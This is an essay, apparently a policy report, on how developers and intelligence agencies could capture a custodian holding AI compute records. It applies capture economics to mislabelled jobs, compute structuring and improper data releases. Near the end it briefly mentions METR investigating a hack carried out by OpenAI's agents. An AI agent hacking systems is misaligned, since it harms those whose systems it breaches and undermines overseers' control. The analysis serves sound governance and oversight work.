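# How AI Developers and Security Agencies Can Capture the Holders of Compute Records

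## What compute records are and who might hold them

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Engineers measure it in operations (single calculations on a chip) or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). A compute record shows who used which chips, for how long and for what kind of work.

Several proposals for governing AI depend on compute records, which somebody would have to hold. Developers, the companies that train advanced models, benefit when an entry is missing or flattering, and intelligence and security agencies benefit when they can read entries for purposes nobody agreed to. One proposed answer is a custodian, a body that holds the records on behalf of others and is neither a developer on record nor the government office that uses them. Nobody appears to run one today.

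### Why governments and researchers want the records

Compute is easier to observe than talent or ideas, which developers also need. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and few companies can supply them. In *Compute Monitoring*, a study of the idea under US constitutional law, Lu (2025) says monitoring appeals to policymakers because they can measure compute and a small number of firms control it.

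*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for systematic record keeping. It argued that records would show governments where AI development is heading, connect heavy users of compute to real legal entities, and help investigators reconstruct events after an accident. Without records, authorities depend largely on what AI companies report about themselves, and Heim, Fist and colleagues expected the incentive to obscure those reports to grow.

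By late 2026 some researchers wanted the records for a more ambitious purpose. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues for "pacing", which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. A developer can evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An overseer therefore has to check that the visible chips do what the company says and that no hidden chips exist. Lifland has medium confidence in the argument, and thinks it holds even for rules that never mention compute, such as a waiting period before a company may use a new model internally.

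*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap on the compute going into more capable AI, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period of very fast progress in which AI improves AI) by a year. Such a cap would give developers more reason to misreport their compute use than they have when the records only feed national statistics, because how one large job is classified could decide whether the company has complied.

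### One record, field by field

Larsen and Dean propose verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a developer regularly reports how it divides its compute among uses and an outside auditor checks the report. The proposal's website (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a log format with invented sample rows. The table below goes through the first row, which describes a research job. The table's last two columns are inferences about what an outsider could do with each field.

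| Field | Sample entry | What a rival developer could learn | What an intelligence agency could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | R&D | The balance between research and serving customers | Which jobs deserve a closer look |
| User | mchen | Who runs the big experiments, and whom to recruit | A named person to watch or approach |
| Chip type | GB200 | What hardware the company has and depends on | Which suppliers matter to the company |
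| Chip-hours | 96,000 | The size and rough cost of the experiment | The pace of a research programme |
| Model | Blank for R&D; "m6-preview" in another row | That an unreleased model exists | When a new system is near, and what to look for |
| Data | train.py, web-mix-v9 | Which code and data mixture the company favours | Which files are worth copying |

The figure of 96,000 chip-hours could mean 1,000 chips running for four days or 4,000 running for one. The format also has a field for the time window, which helps a reader narrow this down. Someone who saw several months of such rows could probably work out a company's research schedule without reading its code.

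Rows for other kinds of work contain information about people outside the company. When a customer uses a model, the "user" field holds the customer's access key or login token, and the log keeps a transcript of the exchange unless the company has agreed not to retain that customer's data. The log also records whether the exchange is used in training. A rival would get a customer list from these rows, and an intelligence agency would learn who asked a model for what. The agency might well value that more than anything in the research rows.

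An accountant can work out the company's totals from the chip type, hours and category of each job. The names, code, datasets and transcripts, which make up most of the sensitive fields, are there so that somebody can test whether the category is right. Holding them would let a custodian catch false categories and so be a better check on developers, but it would also make the custodian a more attractive target for spies.

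US law may protect the two groups differently. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but courts have long held that it does not cover routine business data that a person hands to a third party. Lu concludes that the amendment probably does not protect usage logs but probably does protect content that a customer has encrypted. If Lu is right, an agency could easily obtain the hours and chip types but would find it harder to obtain encrypted datasets. Courts have not settled how the amendment applies to cloud data.

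### From entries to a disclosure

The developer first converts all its chips to a common unit, since a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. Dean and Larsen suggest "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. The developer then multiplies the hours in each entry by a weight for the chip type. If a GB200 counted as two H100s (a made-up ratio), the sample job would count as 192,000 H100-equivalent hours. A category's share is its weighted hours divided by the weighted hours of all the company's chips, including idle ones.

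AI and human reviewers then classify the jobs. Any job that makes models more capable counts as "capabilities" compute, even if it also makes them safer. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, the generation or filtering of training data, the training of stronger models, and internal use of models to support that work. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. Finally, the company estimates its idle compute, such as spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

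In the worked example, 66% of compute counts towards capabilities. This includes 64% for capabilities research and 2% for customer traffic that the company later trains on. Serving other customer traffic takes 19%, monitoring for misuse takes 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% sits idle. In a second example, a company that has slowed down uses a total of 20% of its compute for capabilities and 51% to serve customers.

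Under the proposal, a developer might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with its method, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. The sample matters because mislabeling projects is the easiest way to make the totals look better, and Dean and Larsen expect an error of about 6% to remain even with strong auditing. They also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

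Under VCAD, each company builds its own database, and the auditor comes to inspect it. VCAD therefore supplies a format for compute records and a way to check them, but the developer still holds the records.

### What the law requires now

The closest the United States has come to a national system of compute records was a proposed rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, directed cloud providers to notify the government when foreign customers trained very powerful models. It also required companies to report the location and capacity of their largest computing clusters, and developers to report their large training runs. On 29 January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed the rule to carry out the part on foreign customers. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses.

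The draft covered models that could assist malicious cyber activity and left the Secretary of Commerce to set the criteria for identifying them. Lu objects that such a test could lead providers to look beyond usage figures and inspect their customers' data. The objection also applies to any future custodian of compute records, because a vague purpose lets an agency ask for more data.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The draft rule also drew on an earlier order from Trump's first term, so the revocation did not remove all of its legal basis. Lu, writing in autumn 2025, still treats the rule as a draft, and a draft rule is not legally binding.

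The European Union has a narrower duty in force. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places stricter requirements on models that pose "systemic risk" and uses training compute as a first test to identify them. Article 51 sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and Article 52 requires a developer whose model reaches it to notify the European Commission. These provisions have applied since August 2025. They concern the compute behind a particular model and do not require a running account of how a company divides its chips among uses.

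Three US states have laws on the most advanced AI. California passed SB 53 in 2025 and, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), was still deciding how to implement it a year later. New York has a similar law. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on both. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' duties under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these categories amounts to an account of how compute is divided among uses. Dean and Larsen seem to read the position the same way, since they advise companies to add their disclosures to the safety framework SB 53 already requires, until a regulation requires those disclosures directly.

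California may write that regulation. *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, a 4 December 2026 notice on Senator Josh Becker's official page, describes the bill only in general terms, so the details here come from the press. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) names the bill as the Keeping Human Control of AI Act and dates its introduction to 7 December, the first day of the legislative session. The bill would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much compute they use for safety and for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Each quarter, the state's Office of Emergency Services would review a cap on self-improvement work. Becker said that the bill would apply to five companies, which he did not name, and that the cost of the evaluations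 was still under discussion. The legislature has not yet considered the bill.

Two bills in Congress also rely on outside checks. One, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and produce transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* describes the other, which would require any company that trains a model above a compute threshold to file transparency and incident reports, regardless of revenue. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. As reported, neither bill would create a separate body to hold the underlying records.

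### Three possible holders

A government office is the most familiar choice for holding compute records. It can compel companies to report, punish those that lie, and answer to a legislature. Heim and colleagues suggested a central authority inside the Department of Commerce, and saw an advantage in having one department handle both industrial opportunity and risk. But that would also give the office a reason to go easy on companies whose growth it is supposed to promote. Heim and colleagues also warned that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access that an oversight scheme gave them, and pointed to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to assist the country's intelligence work. If the same office both keeps and uses the records, no outsider can refuse its requests for data.

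Heim and colleagues focused mainly on the cloud provider, the company that owns the data centre and rents out the chips. They compared its role to that of a bank, which keeps records of its customers and reports suspicious transactions. Providers already log what hardware a customer rents and for how long, because they bill for it, and a customer can hardly falsify those figures. They also track power consumption and network traffic. They normally cannot see the customer's code and data, so they have to infer the type of work from records like these. Heim and colleagues cite one line of research in which software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished different kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy. They doubted that this result would hold in commercial data centres, and noted that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm went to a regulator.

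Ownership is a more serious problem for this option. Google develops AI models in its own data centres, and when the paper appeared OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. The paper argues that such cases create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both companies profit from fast progress. It proposes extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for providers. A developer can also spread its work over several providers, so that each sees only part of it.

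These weaknesses are a reason to consider an independent custodian, which would not sell models or rent out chips. It could combine records from several providers and notice discrepancies between the individual records and the total. The custodian would not use the records itself, so an agency that wanted more than the agreed figures would have to ask someone with the authority to refuse. Foreign governments and companies might also trust it more than they would trust one state's agency.

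These advantages are still theoretical. A custodian would hold information that is now scattered across many companies, which would make it a more valuable target than any single developer's log. It would also need money and skilled staff, and most people who understand these logs work for the companies that produce them. Evidence on how a custodian would behave has to come from similar bodies, such as auditors, financial regulators, telephone companies and arms inspectorates, none of which is an exact match.

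### Capture and its two directions

A custodian would work under a mandate, a written list of the purposes for which it may collect, check and release records. A custodian is captured when an outside party causes a lasting shift in its decisions, away from the mandate and toward that party's interests. A single mistake, such as a clerk misreading a log, is not capture. It is also not capture when an agency obtains records through a court order that the mandate allows, even though the agency benefits.

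Industry capture is capture by developers or by the companies that supply their compute. Suppose a developer labels the 96,000-hour job in the sample log as safety research. A custodian that had not been captured would open train.py to check the label. A captured one accepts the label month after month, or agrees that the log can omit the cluster where the job ran. The public disclosure then understates the amount of capabilities research.

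Security capture is capture by intelligence, defence or police agencies. For example, an agency allowed to see only monthly totals asks for the names behind every large research job. The custodian hands them over without the approval its mandate requires, and after a few such requests the agency has a permanent connection to the database. The figures in the published disclosure can all remain correct, so an auditor who checks only those figures would find nothing wrong.

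## How capture works when two outside parties want different things

A developer wants a custodian to overlook something, while an intelligence agency wants it to hand something over. Economists have studied the first kind of favour for decades, mostly in relation to railways, airlines and oil refiners, and have paid less attention to the second. Their models help with both, because the custodian weighs what it gains by agreeing against what it could lose.

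### Few winners and many losers

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler explained how a small industry can get its way against a much larger public. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. One example was the US quota on imported oil, which by his figures cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. The refiners had billions at stake, but the quota cost each of some 200 million Americans only about $25 a year, too little for most of them to study the policy, let alone campaign against it.

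Winners also find it hard to organise, because a firm that pays nothing towards the lobbying still benefits from the result. ProMarket (2021) traces Stigler's answer to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a compact group overcomes this problem more easily than a scattered one. People have associated Stigler's article with capture theory since its publication, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

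Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances, so trucks threatened their business less. Together these factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler also tested the idea on the dates when states began to license various occupations, but admitted the results were not robust. Veterinarians were the only occupation in that sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later. That fits Stigler's view that those who lose from a regulation can resist it when they are few enough to act together.

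Very few companies develop advanced AI, and the bill proposed in California would apply to just five. If one of them gets a large training run left out of its record, it may avoid a costly limit, while each member of the public only gets a slightly less accurate figure that few people read.

An intelligence agency does not have to organise, because it is a single body with its own budget and lawyers. Its requests for logs hurt both the customers whose names and conversations appear in them and the developers whose research plans do. The customers are numerous and scattered, and most would never find out about the requests. The developers are like the livestock farmers, and could be the strongest opponents of security capture if they hear about it.

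A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of Stigler's article, and gives the sentence about industries acquiring their regulation as the main example. Stigler's article also treats the regulator largely as a prize that goes to the best-organised group. It barely covers what happens inside an overseeing body when an inspector finds something awkward.

### A supervisor that can hide what it finds

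Laffont and Tirole (1988) modeled that moment in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1991. In the model, a monopoly firm knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress sets the firm's terms but does not know its costs. An agency between them investigates, and sometimes finds proof of the true costs and sometimes finds nothing. The agency can show Congress any proof it finds or claim that the search failed, but it cannot forge proof.

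When Congress does not know a firm's costs, a low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one, collect the higher payment and keep the difference. Proof of its low costs ends that profit. A high-cost firm earns no such profit whether or not Congress learns the truth, so it has nothing to hide. The firm will therefore pay for the agency's silence only when its costs are low and the agency can prove it.

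The agency stays honest if honesty pays at least as well as silence:

(1 + λ) × (s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

Here s₁ is the agency's income when it reports proof of low costs, s₀ is its income when it reports nothing, and Φ is the profit the firm would lose. λ (lambda) is the cost of passing value from the firm to the agency. If λ is 1, the firm must spend $2 to give the agency $1 of benefit, so a firm with $50 at stake can deliver only $25.

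Some of an inducement's value is lost between the giver and the official, because bribes carry legal risk and officials would rather have cash than an expensive dinner. Laffont and Tirole regard cash bribes as uncommon and list other inducements: hopes of a job, personal friendships, a firm's restraint in criticising the agency, and help for politicians who have influence over it. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) find that a firm may do better by promising an official a job than by making a hidden payment, because the job publicly shows that the firm rewards leniency.

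In the model, Congress can defend against capture by paying the agency more for bringing proof and by shrinking the firm's stake. It shrinks the stake by giving a firm that reports high costs a weaker incentive to save money, which makes it less profitable for a low-cost firm to pretend its costs are high. With both defences in place nobody pays a bribe, but the public still loses because the firm runs less efficiently than it would if the agency were incorruptible. The threat of capture could therefore cost the public a good deal even when an overseer has a clean record.

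Parts of this apply well to compute records. A custodian that opens the code behind a "safety research" job and finds an ordinary training run has the kind of proof the model assumes. It can report the finding or write that the check was inconclusive. The model fits borderline jobs less well because capabilities work has no precise definition. A custodian could favour a developer by judging such a job generously, without hiding any fact, and an outsider would find that hard to prove.

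Reducing the stakes can also help here. Under a hard cap, a company just above the limit has a great deal to gain if one job is missing from the records. If the consequences grew gradually with the size of the excess, the company would gain less from the same omission and have less reason to press the custodian for it.

### The custodian's two decisions

Laffont and Tirole's condition contains no chance of getting caught and no penalty, and nobody in their model wants access to a file. The two conditions below add these features, so they are an adaptation of the model. The first is for a developer that wants something omitted. The custodian hides evidence when

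B > p × F

where B is the benefit that the developer can deliver, p is the chance that someone detects the omission, and F is the penalty the custodian would then suffer. In words, the custodian hides the evidence when the benefit exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty.

An agency that wants access can offer benefits too, but it can also make refusal expensive. It might withhold security clearances that the custodian's staff need, or tell ministers that the custodian is obstructing an investigation. The custodian gives access beyond its mandate when

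A + R > q × F

where A is the benefit the agency offers, R is the cost of refusing, and q is the chance that someone detects the release. Developers can also make threats, for instance of a lawsuit. To keep the example short, B covers everything a developer can bring to bear.

Suppose an omission is worth 50 to a developer, and the developer can give the custodian a benefit worth 25. The agency offers the custodian 10, and the custodian loses 5 if it refuses. The penalty is 40 in either case. All these numbers are invented, as are the chances of detection in the table.

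| Request | Gain from giving way | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | What the custodian does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit a job | 25 | 0.5 | 20 | Gives way |
| Omit a job | 25 | 0.7 | 28 | Holds |
| Give access | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0.05 | 2 | Gives way |
| Give access | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0.375 | 15 | Just holds |
| Give access, after a higher offer | 20 + 5 = 25 | 0.375 | 15 | Gives way |
| Give access, after a higher offer | 20 + 5 = 25 | 0.625 | 25 | Just holds |

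Giving an outside party access to the records is at first much less likely to be detected than omitting a job, because it leaves the published figures unchanged. An omitted job leaves a gap that an outsider might notice by comparing the record with the company's chip purchases or electricity use.

The last two rows show how success against developers can make capture by an agency harder to prevent. Suppose the custodian's overseers improve their checks and raise the chance of catching an omission from 0.5 to 0.7. The custodian now refuses the developer, and the records become more complete. Complete records are worth more to an intelligence agency, so it doubles its offer from 10 to 20. The chance of detection needed to keep the custodian safe from the agency then rises from 0.375 to 0.625. The doubling is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how much an agency's interest would grow.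 But some increase seems hard to avoid, since the fields that let a custodian catch false labels are the ones a spy would want.

If the chance of detection stayed at 0.05, the penalty would have to rise from 40 to 300 to stop the first offer and to 500 to stop the second. But a small non-profit custodian cannot lose more than it has, so threatening to fine it ten times its budget would add no deterrence. Detection therefore probably matters more than punishment for preventing secret releases.

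Rewards, the defence that Laffont and Tirole stress, would work better against omissions than against improper access. At a 0.5 chance of detection, a reward of 5 for each proven false entry would just cover the difference between 20 and 25. Against improper access, a funder could pay the custodian for every request it turned down, but that would also give the custodian a reason to turn down proper requests.

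The example treats the custodian as a single decision-maker who weighs benefits against penalties. In a real organisation, the person who gives in may get the benefit while colleagues bear the penalty, so a penalty of 40 for the organisation might do little to deter that person. But many people would refuse a developer or an agency whatever it offered.

### Whether rival pressures cancel

In 1983 the economist Gary Becker offered a more hopeful account of pressure politics, in which interest groups compete with one another. A subsidy usually costs taxpayers more than it brings the recipients, because taxes and subsidies distort what people do. The greater this waste, the harder taxpayers fight the subsidy and the less recipients lobby for it, so competition eliminates some of the most wasteful favours. By analogy, developers and intelligence agencies might limit each other's influence and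 leave the custodian free to follow its mandate.

In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando tested whether interest groups respond to each other's pressure, using data on the pressure they applied over additions to the US list of endangered species. The groups responded to costs and benefits, but the results did not support the idea that they responded to each other. A single test in a field far from compute records cannot settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that opposing pressures will balance.

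A developer does not want spies to read its research plans, and an agency that reads the records wants them to be complete. Each party therefore has a reason to oppose what the other wants, which seems to favour Becker, but their opposition restrains the custodian only if the party that objects can find out what the custodian has done. Suppose a developer would punish an improper release by imposing a further loss of 20 on the custodian, raising the total penalty from 40 to 60. At a 0.05 chance of detection, the expected penalty is still only 3, against a gain of 15. The added penalty matters when detection is likelier, because the custodian would then refuse the release at a 0.25 chance of detection instead of 0.375.

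A deeper problem with the analogy is that Becker's groups compete for the same money, so one side's gain is the other's loss. But omission and disclosure are separate decisions here, and a custodian can agree to both. If the chance of detection is 0.5 for the omission and 0.05 for the disclosure, the custodian's net gain is 5 from the omission and 13 from the disclosure, or 18 from both.

Bernheim and Whinston modelled bargains of this sort in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986). Several parties each offer a decision-maker a menu of payments, one for every possible decision, and the decision-maker picks the decision that pays best. They had in mind construction contracts, but also bribes and jobs for retiring regulators. In one example, a seller can split an object in two. One bidder values the first part at 6, the second part at 5 and the whole at 8. The other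 values them at 5, 6 and 7. Giving each bidder the part it values more yields a total value of 12, while giving the whole object to one bidder yields at most 8.

The bidders can fail to reach that split because, if each bids only for the whole, neither has a reason to start bidding for a part. But Bernheim and Whinston prove that when the offers truthfully reflect how much each bidder prefers one outcome to another, the decision-maker chooses the outcome with the highest total value to the bidders and itself.

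Economists call such an outcome efficient, but the total gain they measure leaves out everyone who made no offer. A custodian reaches the equivalent of the best split when it sells a developer an omission from the published figures and sells an agency access to the logs. The total excludes any harm to the people who rely on those figures and the customers named in the logs.

Laffont and Tirole reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In one version of their model, the firm's output causes pollution, and an environmental group wants less pollution. The firm wants the agency to hide proof that its costs are low, so it can keep its extra profit. The group wants the agency to hide proof that costs are high, because an uninformed Congress asks a high-cost firm for less output. The two sides never want the agency to hide the same proof, but both gain when Congress knows less. The firm's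 profit even rises as the environmental group grows stronger. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the harms from several pressures "may compound rather than cancel". The result depends on Congress needing the firm. If Congress can shut it down, a stronger environmental group may hurt the firm.

They also describe a case in which a rival helps. A firm serves two groups of customers, one of which costs less to serve. The firm and its customers know which group that is, but Congress does not, and the firm cannot prove it. The group that costs more to serve would pay the firm to lie, since the lie would win it a lower price, while the other group would pay the firm to tell the truth. If both groups can organise, the second offer can offset the first, because both know the same facts and are bidding over the same statement. Developers and intelligence agencies might offset each other in the same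 way when one can get its way only if the other does not, as with whether the custodian should record users' names at all.

The two decisions also affect each other when the penalty can be imposed only once, as with closure. The table instead assumes that the custodian can suffer the penalty of 40 twice. Suppose the penalty is closure, the chance of detection is 0.7 for the omission and 0.4 for improper access, and the agency's offer is still 10. The custodian would refuse the omission alone, because the expected penalty of 28 exceeds the gain of 25. It would also refuse the access request alone, because the expected penalty of 16 exceeds the gain of 15. If both requests arrive together, the total gain is 40. The chance that at least one breach is discovered is 0.82, assuming that the discoveries are independent, so the expected penalty is 32.8. The custodian accepts both requests because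 it expects a net gain of 7.2. A regulator that tested its safeguards against one party at a time would wrongly conclude that they were enough to deter this custodian.

Detection and penalties will most likely have to come from the governments or companies that sponsor the custodian, and several sponsors may do the job worse than one. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) modelled several principals (parties that each set rewards for the same agent) who can see outcomes but not what the agent does. Together, the principals pay no more than necessary for whatever action the agent takes, but it may be the wrong action. Under certain assumptions about effort and risk, each principal counts only its own share of the benefit from extra effort but faces the full extra cost of paying for it. With four equal sponsors, each would count a quarter of the benefit, and the custodian would check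 fewer records than the four would want if they decided jointly.

This paper does not cover bribery, so it applies to a custodian's legitimate sponsors but not to a developer's private favours. As a remedy, it proposes that the principals deal with the agent only through one intermediary. That works only if no principal can bypass the intermediary, and an intelligence agency of one of the sponsoring governments would be well placed to do so.

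### What counts as proof

These models show how a custodian could be vulnerable to capture, but they don't show that any particular custodian has been captured. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists often overlook this difference. They trace part of the problem to Stigler, who held that one should infer a regulation's true purpose from its effects. Almost any public decision benefits somebody, so the existence of a beneficiary is weak evidence of capture.

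Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone alleging capture should first define the public interest precisely enough for others to prove the definition wrong. They should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they should show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough.

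Carpenter and Moss use two well-known cases to illustrate the usual mistakes in identifying capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted. In the second case, the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the US cotton dust rules once they complied with them, and inferred that the firms now valued the rules as a barrier against newcomers. The rules might equally have lasted through inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American law.

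Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting all three requirements. Even there, they find it hard to prove that the airlines acted deliberately and effectively.

A written mandate would make the first requirement easier to meet, because a critic could compare the custodian's conduct with a list of duties instead of arguing about the public interest. Suppose the custodian used to open the code behind 30 of a developer's jobs every month and now opens five. That change favours the developer, but it might have resulted from a budget cut or the departure of the two people who could read the code. To show capture, a critic would need evidence linking the change to the developer, such as messages asking for fewer checks, followed by an instruction to staff.

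Capture can also occur in the writing of the mandate. Carpenter and Moss include the writing of laws in their definition of capture, and Stigler's truck limits were laws. If developers persuade legislators to leave rented data centres out of the mandate, the custodian can comply fully and still produce a misleading record. Inspecting only the custodian would miss this, because the capture happened in the law and the custodian itself was not captured.

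Carpenter and Moss accept that a high standard for diagnosing capture will miss some real cases. They think that diagnosing capture where there is none is now far more common, and that it does harm because people who see capture everywhere tend to conclude that they should abolish the regulator. They distinguish weak capture, where the public still gains something from the regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new scheme. A custodian that overlooks one cluster may still be well worth having, but one that gives an agency a permanent feed of customers' conversations may not be, because without the custodian those conversations would have stayed scattered among many companies.

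### Telling lawful access from security capture

The standard needs some adjustment for an intelligence agency. Carpenter and Moss say that other interests can take the place of industry in their definition, but they have labour unions and activists in mind. National security is itself a public interest, and an agency that reads compute records to stop a theft of model weights may well serve it. So one cannot identify security capture by asking whether the agency or the public benefited.

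The condition A + R > q × F also fails to distinguish obeying a lawful order from giving in to a threat. It is met when a custodian gives in to a threat, and it is also met when a custodian rightly complies with a valid court order that the mandate allows, because refusing would harm the custodian and complying carries no penalty.

The written mandate provides a better test. A release is proper if the mandate lists its purpose, the person named in the mandate approved that particular request beforehand, and the custodian handed over no more than was approved. The custodian should also have kept a record of the release that an independent overseer can read, even if a secret order forbids it to tell anyone else. A release that fails any of these conditions is a breach, and breaches amount to capture once the agency has made them a lasting practice.

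Suppose an agency investigating the theft of a model obtains an order for one user's activity over one week, and the custodian sends only those entries. This is lawful access. Suppose instead that a night-shift employee, told that an attack is under way, sends the agency the names of the users who ran 20 jobs without getting approval, and reports it the next morning. That is a breach, perhaps a serious one, but it isn't capture. If the agency then asks for names every month, and managers stop seeking approval because the agency has complained about delays, the custodian has been captured, even if every request had a sensible reason.

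Bulk approvals are harder to judge. An official might sign a form each month that covers "all large research jobs", so that the paperwork is always in order. If the mandate requires approval of each request, the form doesn't meet that requirement. If the mandate permits bulk approval, the releases are lawful, and the complaint is about the people who wrote the mandate, whom the agency may have lobbied. An open change to the mandate at least gives developers and customers a chance to object, which they don't have when the custodian quietly interprets the existing mandate more loosely.

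The number of refusals is weak evidence for or against capture. A custodian that has never refused an agency may be captured, or the agency may have learned to send only requests that qualify. An overseer could find out more by using the agency's usual channel to send a few test requests that plainly break the mandate, and seeing whether the custodian fills them.

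## How developers can shape the record through what they know

A custodian can end up with a misleading record even if nobody has bribed or threatened it, because it learns most of what it knows from the developer. The developer has facts that the custodian needs and cannot easily check, which is called an information asymmetry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study of technology regulation, treats this asymmetry as one of three conditions that make capture more likely. The other two are rapid technical change and the concentration of resources in a few companies, and both are present in advanced AI.

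The asymmetry leads to capture when the developer uses it to bring about a lasting change in what the custodian checks or accepts.

### Where the custodian takes the developer's word

An engineer starts the 96,000-hour research job from the sample log, the developer's software records it, and the developer's reviewers classify it and add it to a total. An auditor checks the total, and the custodian files the result. By then the developer has made several decisions that the custodian did not see.

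Developers can shape the record through what they count as a job. A single project may include hundreds of small experiments, a main training run and several restarts. If the log lists them separately, each may look too small to deserve a review. Splitting work up to avoid a rule is called compute structuring, and Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers could probably spot it. Dean and Larsen would have each research entry link to the other jobs and AI agents that the work started, so that a reviewer could piece the project back together, but the developer's software writes those links too. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in counting compute could create loopholes, and propose seven principles for accounting standards that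 leave less room for gaming. Without a common standard, each company would define a job according to its own habits.

The developer also chooses how to label a computing job. A team that trains a model to find flaws in software could call the project security research or work on coding ability, and both descriptions might be true. Under VCAD, the job counts as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, but the people who designed the job are best placed to judge whether it does. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both classifying and verifying computing workloads as unsolved problems.

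Idle compute is harder to see because a chip that does nothing leaves little in a log of jobs. If a company had the equivalent of a million H100s, even the 7% in Dean and Larsen's worked example would amount to 23.5 million H100-equivalent hours over a two-week reporting period. At the made-up ratio of two H100s to one GB200, that is enough for more than 120 jobs the size of the sample job.

Finally, the developer knows what it runs on other companies' chips. It may rent chips from several cloud providers, or pay a supplier for finished work without running the chips itself. The mandate's definition of the developer's compute determines whether that work belongs in the record, and if the definition is vague, a company can honestly read it in its own favour.

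Dean and Larsen identify outside compute and wrong labels as problems that can arise without explicit deception. They want each company to state directly that it is doing neither, preferably in a document that carries legal liability, such as its financial disclosures. A chief executive who has to sign such a statement has a reason to find out whether it is true.

### Too much to read

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which companies influence an agency without secrecy, by overloading it with information that may all be accurate. She argued that US administrative law makes agencies deal with the material people send them but doesn't limit how much they can send, so companies have good reason to send a great deal. As the detail piles up, groups with less money can no longer afford to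 follow the decision, and the agency comes to depend on the insiders who can.

Even a cooperative developer would hand over compute logs in bulk. Suppose a company logs 50,000 research jobs a month and a reviewer needs two hours to check the code behind each one. Ten reviewers working 150 hours each could check 750 jobs, or 1.5% of the total. If the company suggests which 750 to check, it gains much of the control over what the audit covers.

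A random sample, such as the 30 or so projects in Dean and Larsen's proposed disclosures, is a good defence against mislabelling. If mislabelled work makes up 10% of the compute in the pool, 30 independent draws have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If it makes up only 2%, the chance falls to 45%. If reviewers recognise a wrong label only half the time, the 96% drops to 79%. These figures hold only if the custodian draws the sample itself and opens the files. Under VCAD, the public would instead get descriptions of the sampled projects in a report that the company publishes.

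A custodian can use AI to analyse its records, but if the model belongs to a developer, that developer can limit how fast the custodian can read them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by OpenAI's agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and some 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 in credits analysing this material with AI models, and had to ask OpenAI several times to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. OpenAI was therefore in a position to decide how fast METR could investigate its agents. A custodian using a developer's model would also have to trust the model's account of that developer's jobs.

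### Getting too close

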